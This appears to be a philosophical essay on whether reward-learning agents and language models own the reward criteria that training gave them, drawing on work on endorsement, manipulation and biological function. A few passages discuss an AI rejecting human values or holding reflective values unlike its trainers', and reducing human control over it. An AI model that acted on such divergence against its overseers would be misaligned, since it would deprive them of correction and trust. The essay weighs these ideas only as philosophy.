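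*Disputing Autonomy* (Anderson 2008) contrasts "structural" replies to the regress, such as Frankfurt's and Bratman's, with "procedural" ones. Procedural replies add conditions on how a person reflects, for instance that the reflection be free of distorting influences. These conditions address origin directly, which means that the causes of an endorsement matter after all. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is hard to separate good influences from bad ones without assuming the idea of self-government one is trying to explain.

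### Whether people escape the regress

People have the problem of origin too, because nobody chose the standards by which they first judged their own motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether the series of endorsements could end in an attitude from which no agent could be alienated. The only candidate it finds is the desire for enough power over one's motives to govern oneself. But if that desire lies behind everything an agent does, it is also present when the agent *fails* to govern itself, so it cannot distinguish self-government from its failure.

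If a standard with outside causes could never make a motive one's own, people wouldn't own their motives, because their standards have outside causes too. It seems more reasonable to accept that an endorsement can count even though something caused it. An artificial agent's endorsement of its reward rule could then count in principle, even if training produced it. Existing agents with learned rewards still don't own them in this way, because they don't endorse anything.

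There may still be an important difference of degree. A person's standards come from many sources, such as parents, friends, books and jobs, and these often disagree, so the person can use one standard to criticise another. Suppose researchers trained a robot's curiosity rule to raise its score in Empty Rooms, and trained the network that judges the rule for the same goal. The network would tend to approve of whatever earned points, so its approval would not be an independent check on the rule. An agent with more varied standards would have a better chance of finding fault with its reward rule, so its endorsement would mean more.

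### Choosing one's values

In the podcast episode *Existentialist Risk* (2024), Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that we cannot align the moral values of an artificial general intelligence with our own, because creating one also means giving it the intellectual capacity it needs for freedom, including the freedom to reject our values. Their argument is about alignment, but it suggests a stricter test of ownership, under which a value is the agent's own only if the agent could have chosen otherwise.

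Frankfurt's account is less demanding because it requires only that the addict want to be moved by the craving, not that the addict could have wanted something else. On a strict endorsement view, a person can even own a desire that they could not will to resist because it is so central to who they are.

Intelligence also probably does not guarantee this freedom. Frankfurt's wanton can have excellent rational abilities and use them only to work out how to satisfy its desires. A very capable machine might do the same. And if people can reject values only on the basis of other values, nobody can choose all of their values from scratch.

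A more modest kind of choice does seem possible. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a young Frenchman must decide between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Bratman would describe his decision as adopting a policy of giving one more weight than the other, even if his beliefs don't settle which is better. An agent that could settle such questions for itself would partly choose its own values. A policy learner trained on a reward has no such choice, because the reward used in each update already assigns a number to what it did.

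Requiring agents to choose their motives, or even just to endorse them, gives odd results for simple agents. A cat doesn't approve of its curiosity, and on both Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts it has no point of view from which it could, yet the curiosity is hardly anyone else's. Watson holds that animals, as we normally think of them, are moved only by appetite and perhaps passion, so their motives cannot conflict with their values as people's can.

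We could make sense of this by separating two kinds of ownership. Frankfurt accepts that both of the unwilling addict's desires are literally the addict's own, and says that identifying with one makes it "more truly" so. Endorsement would then add to a more basic kind of ownership, which the cat has too. Endorsement accounts are mainly about self-government, which matters for questions such as whether to hold someone responsible, so a cat's curiosity can be its own even if the cat does not govern itself.

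Endorsement is also a questionable requirement for adults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have many authentic traits that they don't fully approve of. Someone can regret being impatient, and the impatience is still their own. People can act against their better judgment and still be accountable for what they do.

The cat can't be used to show that a robot owns its reward, though. Neither has a point of view from which to oppose what moves it. If that were enough for ownership, every simple reward-trained robot would own its reward, even one whose designer gave it one point for reaching the goal. There would then be no difference between a simple agent's own criterion and an imposed one. So the basic kind of ownership must depend on something other than a lack of opposition.

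### What language models say about their values

Unlike cats and simple robots, language models can state what they value and whether they approve of it. Such a statement is better evidence of endorsement if the model gives the same answer when someone rewords the question or argues against the answer, and if the answer affects what the model does when acting on it means giving something up.

Consistent behaviour is not enough for endorsement, since all three addicts behave consistently. Molinaro and colleagues found that copies of the same model chose goals in similar ways, but a stable way of choosing goals is not an attitude towards that way of choosing.

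Training can also shape what a model says about its values, so a statement of approval may be just another trained response. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, an essay from December 2025, argues that training meant to make an AI more aligned can suppress or distort its philosophical reasoning, since such reasoning might lead it away from human values. On one view the essay discusses, an AI's real values are those it would settle on after enough reflection, and it should not assume that these match anyone else's. If so, even a stable statement of approval would be weak evidence of the model's real values, because training might have discouraged the reflection that would have led it to different ones.

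Few people would meet that standard either, since few have thought their values through. Watson concedes that it is something of a fiction to credit most people with a coherent plan of life, but says we all have more or less long-term aims and principles that we are willing to defend. A fairer test of a language model would likewise be whether it can defend the values it states and whether they guide what it does.

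## Ownership by history: upbringing, evolution and manipulation

A person could pass that test with values that somebody else had secretly installed. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä quote an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann loves the subject and works on it twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Beth has thought for years about how to live and has concluded that many other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann but fails to persuade her, so he hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now enjoys working all day and fully approves of her new life when she reflects on it.

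Mele thinks Beth's devotion to work is less her own than Ann's, even though both women endorse theirs, so endorsement is not enough for ownership. The two women now think alike, so the difference must lie in how they came to think that way. *Historical* accounts therefore add the condition that a motive is someone's own only if they acquired it in an acceptable way. Frankfurt, who holds that the causes of a motive don't matter, would have to accept Beth's new values as hers.

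Philosophers mostly use manipulation cases to discuss autonomy or moral responsibility, both of which require more than the basic ownership a cat has of its curiosity. According to *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024), John Martin Fischer thinks that someone can be responsible without being autonomous, and that our reactions to manipulated people reflect their loss of autonomy.

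### What counts as an acceptable history

John Christman started from theories like Frankfurt's and added a condition about how the desire developed. On the resulting view, as Mele describes it in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had. This lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational. Suppose a doctor learns that her parents praised her as a child whenever she played with a toy stethoscope. If she can think about this clearly and doesn't mind, her wish to practise medicine meets these conditions. Beth's case shows that it matters when we ask, because she would have resisted the new desire before the brainwashing but would not mind it afterwards.

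In Mele's own account, people can assess, endorse and sustain their values, and an influence *bypasses* these capacities if it changes their values without involving them. The dean's attempts at persuasion relied on Beth's judgment, but the brainwashing bypassed it. Bypassing can't always take away ownership or responsibility, though, because it happens to everyone. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, describe Mele's example of Carl, who has promised himself not to eat snacks. Hidden messages give him one extra urge a day, which he could always resist, and he gives in about 5% of the time. It makes little difference to his responsibility for those snacks whether a hidden message or ordinary hunger caused the urge.

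Mele is more concerned about "practically unsheddable" values, which a person, given their psychology, cannot voluntarily remove or greatly weaken. If the person did not bring about this inability themselves, the value may be compelled and therefore not authentically theirs.

Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action only if the *mechanism* that produced it, such as ordinary deliberation, responds to reasons and is the person's own. In their 1998 book, they argue that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. Roughly, this means coming to see themselves, on good evidence, as the source of what they do and as fair targets for praise and blame. Most children learn this gradually, as adults hold them to account.

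### How timing changes the result

The learned reward network in Empty Rooms was finished before the robot that uses it began to learn. The robot had no earlier values to erase and no capacity for control to bypass, so its history is more like that of a baby born with hunger than like Beth's.

However, the absence of bypassing does not make the reward the robot's own. Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with values it cannot shed. The devil bypasses nothing, because the agent had no capacities beforehand, but Mele still regards those values as compelled. He says the same about agents whose values someone engineers before they have any control over their mental lives. So a reward fixed before the robot's life begins involves no bypassing, but it may still count as compelled on Mele's account.

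LIRPG changes the reward during the agent's life, which makes it look more like the dean's treatment of Beth. But Beth lost values that she had refined over many years, whereas a LIRPG agent starts with a random reward function and never assesses it, before or after an update. The changes also depend on what the agent did and how well it went, as they do when a person learns from experience. LIRPG cannot bypass the agent's capacity to judge its reward, because the agent has no such capacity.

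FAST's program is fixed, but its network trains on the agent's own actions. Similarly, a duckling hatches with a tendency to follow a large moving thing it sees early on, but whether it follows its mother or a farmer depends on which is there. With FAST, we have to decide whether we are asking about the rule or about what the network has learned. The rule was in place from the start, like the reward network in Empty Rooms. What the network has learned is more plausibly the agent's own, since an agent with different habits would have ended up with different rewards. But the agent did not choose what its network learned, just as the duckling did not choose what it learned to follow.

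Gideon Yaffe's account separates the three systems better. As De Marco and Cyr explain it, Yaffe compares two people who spend their childhoods confined in a dark room, one by a jailer who wants to make them docile and the other through bad luck. Both become docile. If the first had started to turn out differently, the jailer would have stepped in, but the second person's bad luck would not have changed to keep them docile. The jailer's prisoner therefore could have turned out in fewer ways. Yaffe allows that something could track and correct a person in this way without intending to.

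LIRPG does roughly this. If the policy drifts away from actions that earn points, the next changes to the reward tend to push it back. A finished reward network can also correct the agent. The one in Non-stationary ABC turned the agent away from its favourite object. FAST does not correct the agent towards anything, because its network only learns to imitate what the agent does.

| System | Would the agent have resisted? (Christman) | Did anything bypass its control? (Mele) | Has it taken responsibility? (Fischer and Ravizza) | Does the reward rule keep correcting it? (Yaffe) |
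|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward network in Empty Rooms | No answer | No, it had none | No | Yes |
| LIRPG | No answer | No, it had none | No | Yes |
| FAST | No answer | No, it had none | No | No |

Christman's test gives no answer for these agents because none of them can pay attention to how its reward developed. We could imagine a robot that can, but we would have to decide what it cares about, and that would determine whether it resisted that development. Fischer and Ravizza's test gives an answer, but it gives the same one for a cat, so it seems to test for responsibility more than for the basic kind of ownership that a cat has.

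Yaffe's test also depends on whether the reward network is part of the agent. If it isn't, it resembles the jailer, but if it is, the agent is correcting itself, as people do when they set an alarm because they know they will want to stay in bed.

### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom uses cases of manipulation to argue against *compatibilism*, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. He describes four cases in which Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons. In each, Plum can respond to reasons, and his higher-order desires support what he does.

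1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum thinks about what to do. This makes his reasoning strongly selfish, and he decides to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. Many years later, this leads him to the same decision.
3. Plum grows up in a selfish community, which gives him the same tendencies.
4. Plum develops these tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world where nobody manipulates him.

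The argument needs the premises that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects responsibility. For example, Pereboom thinks it can't matter whether the programming happens a few seconds or forty years before the murder. Together, these premises imply that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. Pereboom adds that the best explanation for all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

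One can make the same argument about ownership. If the selfishness that comes from the button is not Plum's own, and nothing relevant changes from one case to the next, then selfishness that develops in ordinary life is not his own either. Asking whether a robot owns its reward would then be pointless, because nobody would own any of their motives in a deterministic world. Anyone who thinks people own their curiosity and trained robots don't has to find a step between the cases where ownership changes.

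A relevant difference plausibly lies between the first case and the second. In the first, Plum's selfishness comes from a button press and may be quite unlike him. In the second, he has been selfish all his life, and it is hard to see whose selfishness it would be if not his. A reward fixed before an agent's life begins is like the second case.

### Mele's zygote argument

In another of Mele's examples, all the manipulation happens before birth. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the exact state of her deterministic universe and all its laws, so she can work out which zygote will grow into a person who will bring it about. She creates that zygote, which becomes Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks carefully, judges that a certain action is best, and does it, bringing about the event as Diana planned.

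The first premise is that the way Diana made Ernie's zygote prevents him from being free or responsible. The second is that there is no relevant difference between how his zygote came to exist and how any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe. The conclusion is that nobody in such a universe is free or responsible. Mele does not think compatibilists have to accept this conclusion. He expects them to reject the first premise and treat Ernie as free, given what he is like as an adult.

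A robot with a ready-made reward resembles Ernie, but researchers know much less than Diana about what their creation will do. Zheng and colleagues' outer loop selected a reward network for how well it worked on average over many lifetimes, and nobody planned what a particular robot would do in a particular building. Their method is more like altering a zygote to produce a curious child than like planning one act thirty years ahead.

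*Artificial Moral Agency*, a thesis by Zacharus Gudmunsen, argues that Ernie's autonomy depends on how much Diana plans. If she cares only about one act and leaves the rest of his character as nature would have made it, he may lack autonomy over that act but still have it in most of his life. If she plans everything he does, he has no autonomy. A learned reward doesn't fit either case well, because it influences nearly everything the robot does but determines very little of it exactly.

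### The argument that robots can't own what others engineered

Hakli and Mäkelä apply Mele's account to robots. Other critics usually name something that robots lack, such as emotions, and engineers reply that they will build it. Hakli and Mäkelä assume for the sake of argument that engineers succeed in building a robot that can feel, reflect on its values and identify with those it finds best supported. They argue that the robot would still not be responsible, because of how it came to be that way.

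Their argument also covers learning. A robot can change in ways its designers did not predict, but it cannot learn without already having some objective, such as a reward function to maximise. They treat this objective as something the robot wants. Since the robot did not choose this desire and can't shed it, they conclude that the desire is compelled, and so are the actions that stem from it. They contrast the robot with a man whose tyrannical father raises him to be a soldier. He becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing, and ends up as a peace activist who has given up nearly all his old values.

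The argument still largely applies to learned rewards, which no person writes, because Hakli and Mäkelä say that the source of compulsion need not be an agent. But it may exclude too many motives. If every motive that people did not choose and cannot shed were compelled, hunger and parents' love for their children would not be people's own either. Something else has to distinguish the robot from the parent. The difference could be that the parent has other values that support the love, but Hakli and Mäkelä have granted the robot values it can reflect on, so it might have such support too.

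They reply that humans may also be products of outside causes, but that the *kind* of cause matters, and engineering is more like brainwashing than like growing up. *Artificial Moral Agency* objects that this assumes what they need to show. Fischer agrees that history matters and that brainwashing is the wrong sort of history, yet thinks that Plum's way of reasoning is his own in the second case. To answer Fischer, they need a historical condition that ordinary people meet but Ernie and robots don't.

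### Starting from the other end

A *hard-line* reply accepts that the manipulated person is responsible after all. Michael McKenna's version runs Pereboom's argument backwards, starting with the fourth case, where nobody manipulates Plum. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to say that Plum is not responsible in that case, so they should leave the matter open. Since Pereboom says that nothing relevant changes between neighbouring cases, they should also leave it open in the third case, then the second, then the first.

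McKenna also points to real people who change radically without foreseeing or controlling it, such as some new parents and religious converts. We usually treat their new values as their own. McKenna suggests that our intuitions may be unreliable in thought experiments involving buttons and brain surgery, because they developed alongside ordinary practices like this one.

McKenna's hard-line reply works less well for existing robots than for Plum, because it relies on all four Plums being otherwise alike. A curious person also has memories, other interests and the ability to reflect, while a FAST agent has only the effects of its training. The reply therefore removes one objection to a robot's ownership of its criteria but gives no positive reason to believe in it.

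McKenna has also suggested a compromise that applies more easily to robots. People manipulated as adults can be responsible for what they do next, but for fewer things, because they are not responsible for the character they act from. Similarly, a robot's learned habits could be more its own than the reward rule that shaped them.

### Looking for a relevant difference

*Soft-line* replies accept that the manipulated person is not responsible but deny the second premise, that there is no relevant difference between that person and everyone else. Pereboom points out in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that this requires a plausible condition for responsibility that some manipulated people fail to meet.

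One option is to appeal to bypassing, which explains what is wrong in Beth's case but not what would be wrong in Ernie's, because Diana did all her work before Ernie had any capacities to bypass. A defender can combine the two kinds of reply, as Fischer does, and say that Plum's selfishness is his own only in the second case. Applied to learned rewards, this combination would count against changing the values of an agent that can already assess them, but not against giving a new agent its first values.

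The other option is to say that the presence of a manipulator is what matters. Robyn Repko Waller holds that people deserve less praise or blame for an action if somebody else effectively intended them to do it and intervened to bring it about. This covers both Beth and Ernie, but it has trouble with Natalie, a kind woman who goes to sleep during a strange electromagnetic storm. The storm gives her a murderer's values, and the next day she kills her neighbour. Many people think Natalie is no more responsible than if a scientist had given her those values, yet her case involves no manipulator.

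Yaffe's idea of tracking has a different problem. De Marco and Cyr imagine manipulators who die as soon as they have finished. They can no longer correct their victim, but the victim still seems unfree. Being subject to correction is therefore not the whole explanation, though it may explain why some histories are worse than others.

### Whether a designer's intention makes a difference

Animals evolved curiosity without anyone intending it, whereas researchers deliberately set up the outer loop that shapes a robot's curiosity. If an intention behind a criterion is what makes it alien to the agent, this difference would explain why a cat owns its curiosity and a robot doesn't.

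Fischer argues against this by changing Diana's story. In his version, she assembles exactly the same zygote by accident, with no plans for Ernie. Ernie's life goes the same way, and it is hard to see why Diana's intentions thirty years earlier should affect whether he is responsible. Watson likewise thinks the difference between natural and purposeful causes doesn't matter to freedom.

*Artificial Moral Agency* agrees that intentions don't matter but holds that it matters whether the cause was an agent. It builds on Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's definition of an action's *causal source* as the earlier factor most reliably connected to it across many circumstances. When you travel home, the source is usually your decision to go, because if you had decided to stay, you would almost certainly have stayed. On Gudmunsen's condition, a person's action is not autonomous if its source is somebody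 else's action, whether deliberate or not. Natural causes don't take away autonomy. Choosing to conceive doesn't make parents the source of their child's character, because that choice has no reliable connection with which genes the child gets.

The condition counts against most artificial agents. Gudmunsen thinks these include agents produced by present-day evolutionary methods, because what they do depends more on the designer than on the simulated evolution. Learned rewards offer some support for this. In LIRPG's two-action example, swapping the task rewards also reversed the learned rewards. But the designer's aims do not always determine the reward so directly. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, whether the best reward function favoured the designer's preferred food depended on the agent's lifetime. Designers usually choose the lifetime too, though they may not foresee its effects.

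Gudmunsen accepts that if a storm gave Beth exactly the values the dean wanted, she would be autonomous, but if the dean had arranged the storm, she would not. Many people will find this hard to believe, and it seems wrong for ownership, because Beth loses the values she spent years working out just as completely either way. Xiaofei Liu argues that cases like this favour theories about manipulators over theories about bypassing, but De Marco concludes that they give no reason to switch.

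Dogs are a useful test case for inborn motives. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd, much as an outer loop selects rewards, and Gudmunsen counts dogs as designed, though perhaps only barely. If a wild animal had evolved an identical urge to herd, it would be strange to say that its urge was its own but the sheepdog's was not. The breeders' intention doesn't seem to affect whose urge it is, though it does affect whom we blame if the dog chases a cyclist, and it may affect whose interests the urge serves.

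The same should go for learned rewards. The researchers' intentions don't by themselves prevent a robot from owning its curiosity, and a robot doesn't own its curiosity just because a blind search found the rule. This removes the most obvious reason for treating outer loops differently from evolution, but something must still make the curiosity the robot's own.

### Training and teaching

Parents and teachers also influence what children want, often on purpose, but people don't usually conclude that the children's interests belong to someone else. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) want artificial agents that people can influence in a similar way. They argue that an agent that decided everything for itself, with no regard for what people need, would be useless and perhaps dangerous, but one that needed instructions at every step would hardly count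 as intelligent.

They solve this by adopting a weaker notion of autonomy, which only requires an agent to be autotelic. A teacher can still influence how the agent represents goals or how often it picks each one. In Empty Rooms, for example, a teacher might point out to a robot that a corner is worth exploring, and the robot would then decide whether to practise getting there.

Sigaud and colleagues base this on three ways in which children learn. In direct instruction, a tutor sets each goal. In free play, children discover things alone. In guided play, which they report is thought to work best, a tutor helps with the child's own discoveries. They describe research in which some children played with a toy before an adult showed them what to do, while others saw the demonstration first. Playing first allowed the children to develop their own motivations, which the adult could then work with.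 An outer loop reverses this order, because it fixes what the robot will find rewarding before the robot explores.

Good tutoring is also temporary. Tutors break up hard tasks, keep children from giving up, and then help less as the children improve. Children gradually take over the tutor's part, first by talking themselves through a task aloud and later silently, until they can judge their own work. Sigaud and colleagues call this internalisation. Of the six kinds of agent in their checklist, only one, a system called GANGSTR trained with a teaching protocol called HME, fully had it. In Empty Rooms, by contrast, the learned reward keeps supplying the rewards for as long as the robot learns, and the robot never takes over the job of judging them.

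The weaker notion of autonomy can't distinguish teaching from brainwashing. Suppose the teacher secretly edits the robot's code so that it picks the north-east corner nine times out of ten. The robot still sets its own goals and learns from its own signals, so it is still autotelic. Sigaud and colleagues want teaching to happen through natural social interaction, which would rule out such edits, but their definition of autonomy doesn't include this requirement. Even social influence isn't always respectful. Sigaud and colleagues note that tutors often try to keep a child working on the tutor's goal instead of the child's own, and Plum's selfish community in Pereboom's third case also used social influence.

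The distinction seems to depend on whether the influence works through the learner's own judgment, so it matters more for language models than for simple robots. A new robot has no judgment for training to bypass, but a language model can often discuss reasons for and against a value before further training changes that value. Giving the model an argument in conversation would be closer to teaching, while adjusting its weights until it approves of the new value would be closer to what happened to Beth, at least if the model already had values of its own.

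Recent work applies these arguments to AI. Gudmunsen argues in *Designing responsible agents* that designed agents can be responsible on all the mainstream theories, though some of the theories make such agents much harder to build. The forum post *On the incoherence of pure self-creation* discusses the worry that a language model endorses its values only because of its training. It quotes the reply that what matters is whether the model's present values are coherent, endorsed on reflection and able to guide what it does. But Beth's new values also meet all three conditions, so this reply will not satisfy anyone who thinks Beth lost something.

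Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, go further than Sigaud and colleagues. Building on Alan Turing's comparison of learning machines to children, they propose parenting that supports an AI's autonomy, in which people gradually reduce their control as the system develops. On a historical account, this could give the AI a better history than training alone, since its later values could come from its own reflection. But reducing control helps only if the system can use the freedom. If researchers stopped supervising a FAST agent, it would keep following the same curiosity rule, because it has no way to reconsider the rule.

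## Whose purpose a learned reward serves

On the third account of ownership, a criterion is the agent's own if it serves the agent's purposes, and not only those of whatever shaped it. A FAST agent would keep seeking out places where it behaves differently, so the question is whether doing so serves the agent's purposes. This assumes that the agent has purposes, which is far from obvious for a policy learner in a grid world.

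### Functions that come from selection

Philosophers of biology can explain purpose without assuming that anyone intended it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why the thing is there. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. Ruth Millikan later developed a similar idea, on which a function sets a standard that a thing can fail to meet. A malformed heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because it descends from hearts that spread by pumping.

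Wright's proposal seems to allow too many functions. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, cites Christopher Boorse's counterexample of a leaking gas hose. The leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, yet poisoning people is not what the leak is for. Butlin follows Nicholas Shea, who instead names particular processes that create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Both processes preserve features that have the right effects, and over time they can build complex abilities.

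By this standard, learned reward rules have functions. In the Boxes experiment, the search favoured a reward for opening boxes because agents with that reward ate more, so the reward's function is to get the agent fed. FAST's function is to make agents cover a grid. But a heart has a function without having goals, and having a part with a function does not give a system goals either.

### When a learner has goals

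Butlin argues that a system can have goals only if it learns to do things because of what they lead to. AlexNet, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, does not learn this way. During training it receives the correct label after each answer, and its answer has no effect on which image comes next. DQN, which plays Atari games, affects what it sees next with every move. Its training credits a reward to the earlier moves that made it possible, so it learns to choose moves because of their consequences. On Butlin's account, DQN therefore has the goal of getting more reward over a whole episode, and AlexNet has no goal.

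A trained system therefore still has goals after engineers stop its learning, because the earlier learning explains what it does. A system that solves bandit problems is generally not an agent, because its choices never change the situation it faces.

Butlin does not discuss learned rewards, but the account seems to apply differently to the two loops. The robot in Empty Rooms learned from intrinsic reward, so its goal is to get intrinsic reward. The outer loop shaped the reward network to increase points, so increasing points is the network's *function*. The designer's objective explains why the robot has its goal, but is not itself the robot's goal.

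This gives the robot a purpose, but the standard is low. A robot whose designer gives it one point for reaching a square would have a goal in the same sense. Butlin wants to separate systems that have goals from systems that don't, and the account does this well, but it was not meant to separate an agent's own goals from imposed ones.

### Dennett's survival machine

*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a thought experiment in which you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule for four hundred years. The capsule will need energy and protection, and you can't rely on anyone to look after it. A good location for a fixed shelter might not stay good, so you build a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. You can't foresee what the robot will meet, which may include other sleepers' robots looking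 for the same energy. It will have to make its own plans, decide which robots to cooperate with, and perhaps pursue projects you never thought of.

Dennett argues that if the robot's purposes are not real because they derive from yours, then human purposes are not real either. Natural selection built human bodies in ways that helped genes get copied, so people are what the biologist Richard Dawkins calls survival machines for their genes. The paper *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* calls this strategy surprising, because Dennett accepts that what goes on in a computer gets its meaning from elsewhere and argues that human thought does too. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) says he was dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed the comparison, since biologists do not dispute the facts behind it.

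The argument resembles the manipulation arguments about Ernie and Plum, but it concerns purposes rather than responsibility. It works well against the claim that a trained criterion must belong to the trainer. However, the sleeper differs from the genes in having interests, since what the robot does determines whether the sleeper is alive and pleased in four hundred years. A gene's "interest" is only shorthand for the effects that make copies of it more common. Designers are more like the sleeper than like genes, because a robot that collects points does so for a designer who wants them, whereas a person's appetites can lead to children without serving anyone else's wishes.

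This difference doesn't prevent the robot from having purposes too, because a criterion can serve two parties. The pupil's interest in mathematics, for example, serves both the pupil and the school. Whether the robot's criterion also serves the robot depends on whether anything counts as serving the robot.

### Acting against the genes

People seem to have purposes of their own because they sometimes act in ways that don't help spread their genes. Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, distinguish being good at spreading one's genes from being good at achieving one's goals. The two usually coincide. Not walking into trees, for example, helps with both. But people use contraception to enjoy sex without having children, and they play chess, which does little to spread their genes.

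The two can also differ in simple choices. Suppose a light comes on at the left 70% of the time and at the right 30%, and someone earns money for each correct guess. Guessing left every time is right 70% of the time. People and rats tend instead to match the frequencies, guessing left 70% of the time and right 30%, which is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Stanovich and West cite an argument that matching could still be a stable strategy in evolution. If so, natural selection may have given people a habit that costs them money.

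In a review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, Blackmore explains how Stanovich thinks such differences arise. The genes of a bacterium can specify what it does in each circumstance. NASA's engineers could not control a Mars explorer this way because signals take too long to arrive, so they gave it general goals and enough intelligence to work out the rest. Genes similarly keep people on a "long leash". A learned reward that favours one particular action is a short leash. The reward network in Empty Rooms is a somewhat longer one because the robot still has to discover how to move.

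But a long leash only allows the agent's behaviour to diverge from what shaped it. Stanovich, in *The Robot's Rebellion*, thinks people can go further because they can understand where their goals came from and define new ones. In a 2007 Point of Inquiry interview, *Keith Stanovich*, he connects this with Frankfurt's desires about desires. A person on a diet who empties the fridge in the morning is protecting a considered goal from an appetite that will be stronger by evening. Like Watson, he thinks people can judge some of their goals only by relying on other goals. He compares this to repairing a boat at sea, where one has to stand on some planks to replace others and may be standing on a rotten one.

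Blackmore accepts most of this but asks why a person should side with the "vehicle", the body that carries the genes. Someone might reason equally well and decide to put the whole ecosystem first. This is a good objection to the idea that reflection must lead people to serve themselves. It is weaker against the purpose test, because a person who cares about an ecosystem has made its survival one of their purposes. But it shows that "serves the agent's purposes" cannot simply mean "benefits the agent".

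No policy learner with a learned reward can rebel in this way. Even the agent that avoided fish in Sorg's experiment was only following its reward function.

### Something at stake for the agent

A rival view starts from what can go well or badly for the agent itself. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, respond to an earlier critique of three assumptions in the field: that research should focus on the environment instead of the agent, that learning is a search for a final solution, and that goals amount to maximising reward. They argue that an agent whose reward function comes from an engineer has only "borrowed" standards of success. Adding a curiosity bonus does not change this, because it replaces one human-designed objective with another.

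One apparent remedy is *homeostatic reward*, which rewards an agent for keeping internal quantities, such as temperature or blood sugar, near a target called a setpoint. Suppose a robot's setpoint is a full battery, and its drive is the square of the missing fraction of its charge. Charging from 60% to 90% reduces the drive from 0.16 to 0.01, which gives a reward of 0.15. Charging from 90% to 100% gives only 0.01. The reward depends on what the robot needs, and a robot that ignores that need will eventually stop working.

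The formula alone does not give an agent anything to lose, though. Metoyer's agents had a reward of the same form, with "needs" to pick things up and open doors, but nothing happened to an agent that left those needs unmet. Even in animals, the origin of the setpoints needs explaining. Hamidi and Deacon explain reward by setpoints and setpoints by evolution, then argue that the explanation cannot stop there, because evolution has no aims and needs organisms that already maintain and copy themselves.

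They use thermodynamics to end the regress. A candle flame is an organised process, but it burns the wax that keeps it going, whereas an organism uses energy to preserve the conditions it depends on. Their model of the simplest system that does this combines two chemical processes. In one, a set of molecules speed up each other's production, and in the other, molecules assemble into a container. Either process alone would run down. The reactions supply material for the container, and the container keeps the reacting molecules together, so the whole system can repair itself after damage. The system can succeed or fail at persisting, and no observer or designer has to set that standard.

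By this test, none of the systems with learned rewards has a purpose of its own. Empty Rooms discards the robot's policy after 200 episodes, whether or not the robot found the goal, and carries the reward network over to the next robot. The network is therefore a little like a gene, with the robot as its temporary vehicle, but it does nothing to maintain itself either.

The view does not rule out all artificial agents. If chemists assembled a bacterium from scratch, it would have as much at stake as any other bacterium, whatever they wanted it for. Hamidi and Deacon say that engineers might be able to reproduce the mechanism they describe. They consider the mechanism necessary for agency but not sufficient for human agency, and they have not shown how it would work in a brain.

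It seems too strict to require every purpose to contribute to self-maintenance. A person may die to save a stranger, and saving the stranger is as much their own purpose as anything could be. A more plausible version requires only that the agent have some stake in how things go, and allows its other purposes to go beyond that stake. Requiring a stake still excludes the robot in Empty Rooms.

### The freeze-and-change test

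Whatever purposes are, one can test whether a learned criterion still follows the objective that shaped it. Gershman objected that methods such as LIRPG tie the reward to an outside score. The following experiment cuts that tie:

1. Train a reward rule on one outer objective.
2. Freeze the rule, so that no later result can change its parameters.
3. Change the outer objective, so that different behaviour now scores well.
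4. Train new agents on the frozen rule alone, and record what they pursue.

For comparison, one would also train a second rule on the new objective. If agents with the frozen rule behave just like agents with the second rule, the criterion still serves the designer's current purpose. If they keep doing what scored well under the old objective, the criterion no longer serves that purpose.

Zheng and colleagues carried out part of this test. They froze the reward network and trained new agents with different actions or a different learning method, but they did not change what counted as success. They expect the network to work for agents with new actions "as long as the goal remains the same", a condition the full test would drop. Alet and colleagues did change the objective. They selected programs for covering a grid and later scored them on landing a spacecraft. However, their agents also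 received the new task reward through the combiner, so they were not learning from the old rule alone.

### Predictions for the bandit and Empty Rooms

In the two-action bandit, one outer update produced intrinsic rewards of about +0.062 for action 1 and −0.062 for action 2. Suppose those rewards are frozen and the task now rewards action 2 instead. The prediction is that a new agent that learns only from the frozen rewards will still come to prefer action 1, so it will get steadily worse at the new task as it learns. With the same step size as before, its probability of choosing action 1 should rise from 50% to 90% in a little over 100 updates. An agent that learned directly from the original task reward would need only 13, because the difference in reward between the two actions would be 1 instead of about 0.12.

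This prediction is very likely to hold. The frozen rule contains two numbers and receives no information about the task, so the change of objective cannot affect it. On Butlin's account, a bandit learner has no goals, so its persistence could not show that it has a purpose of its own.

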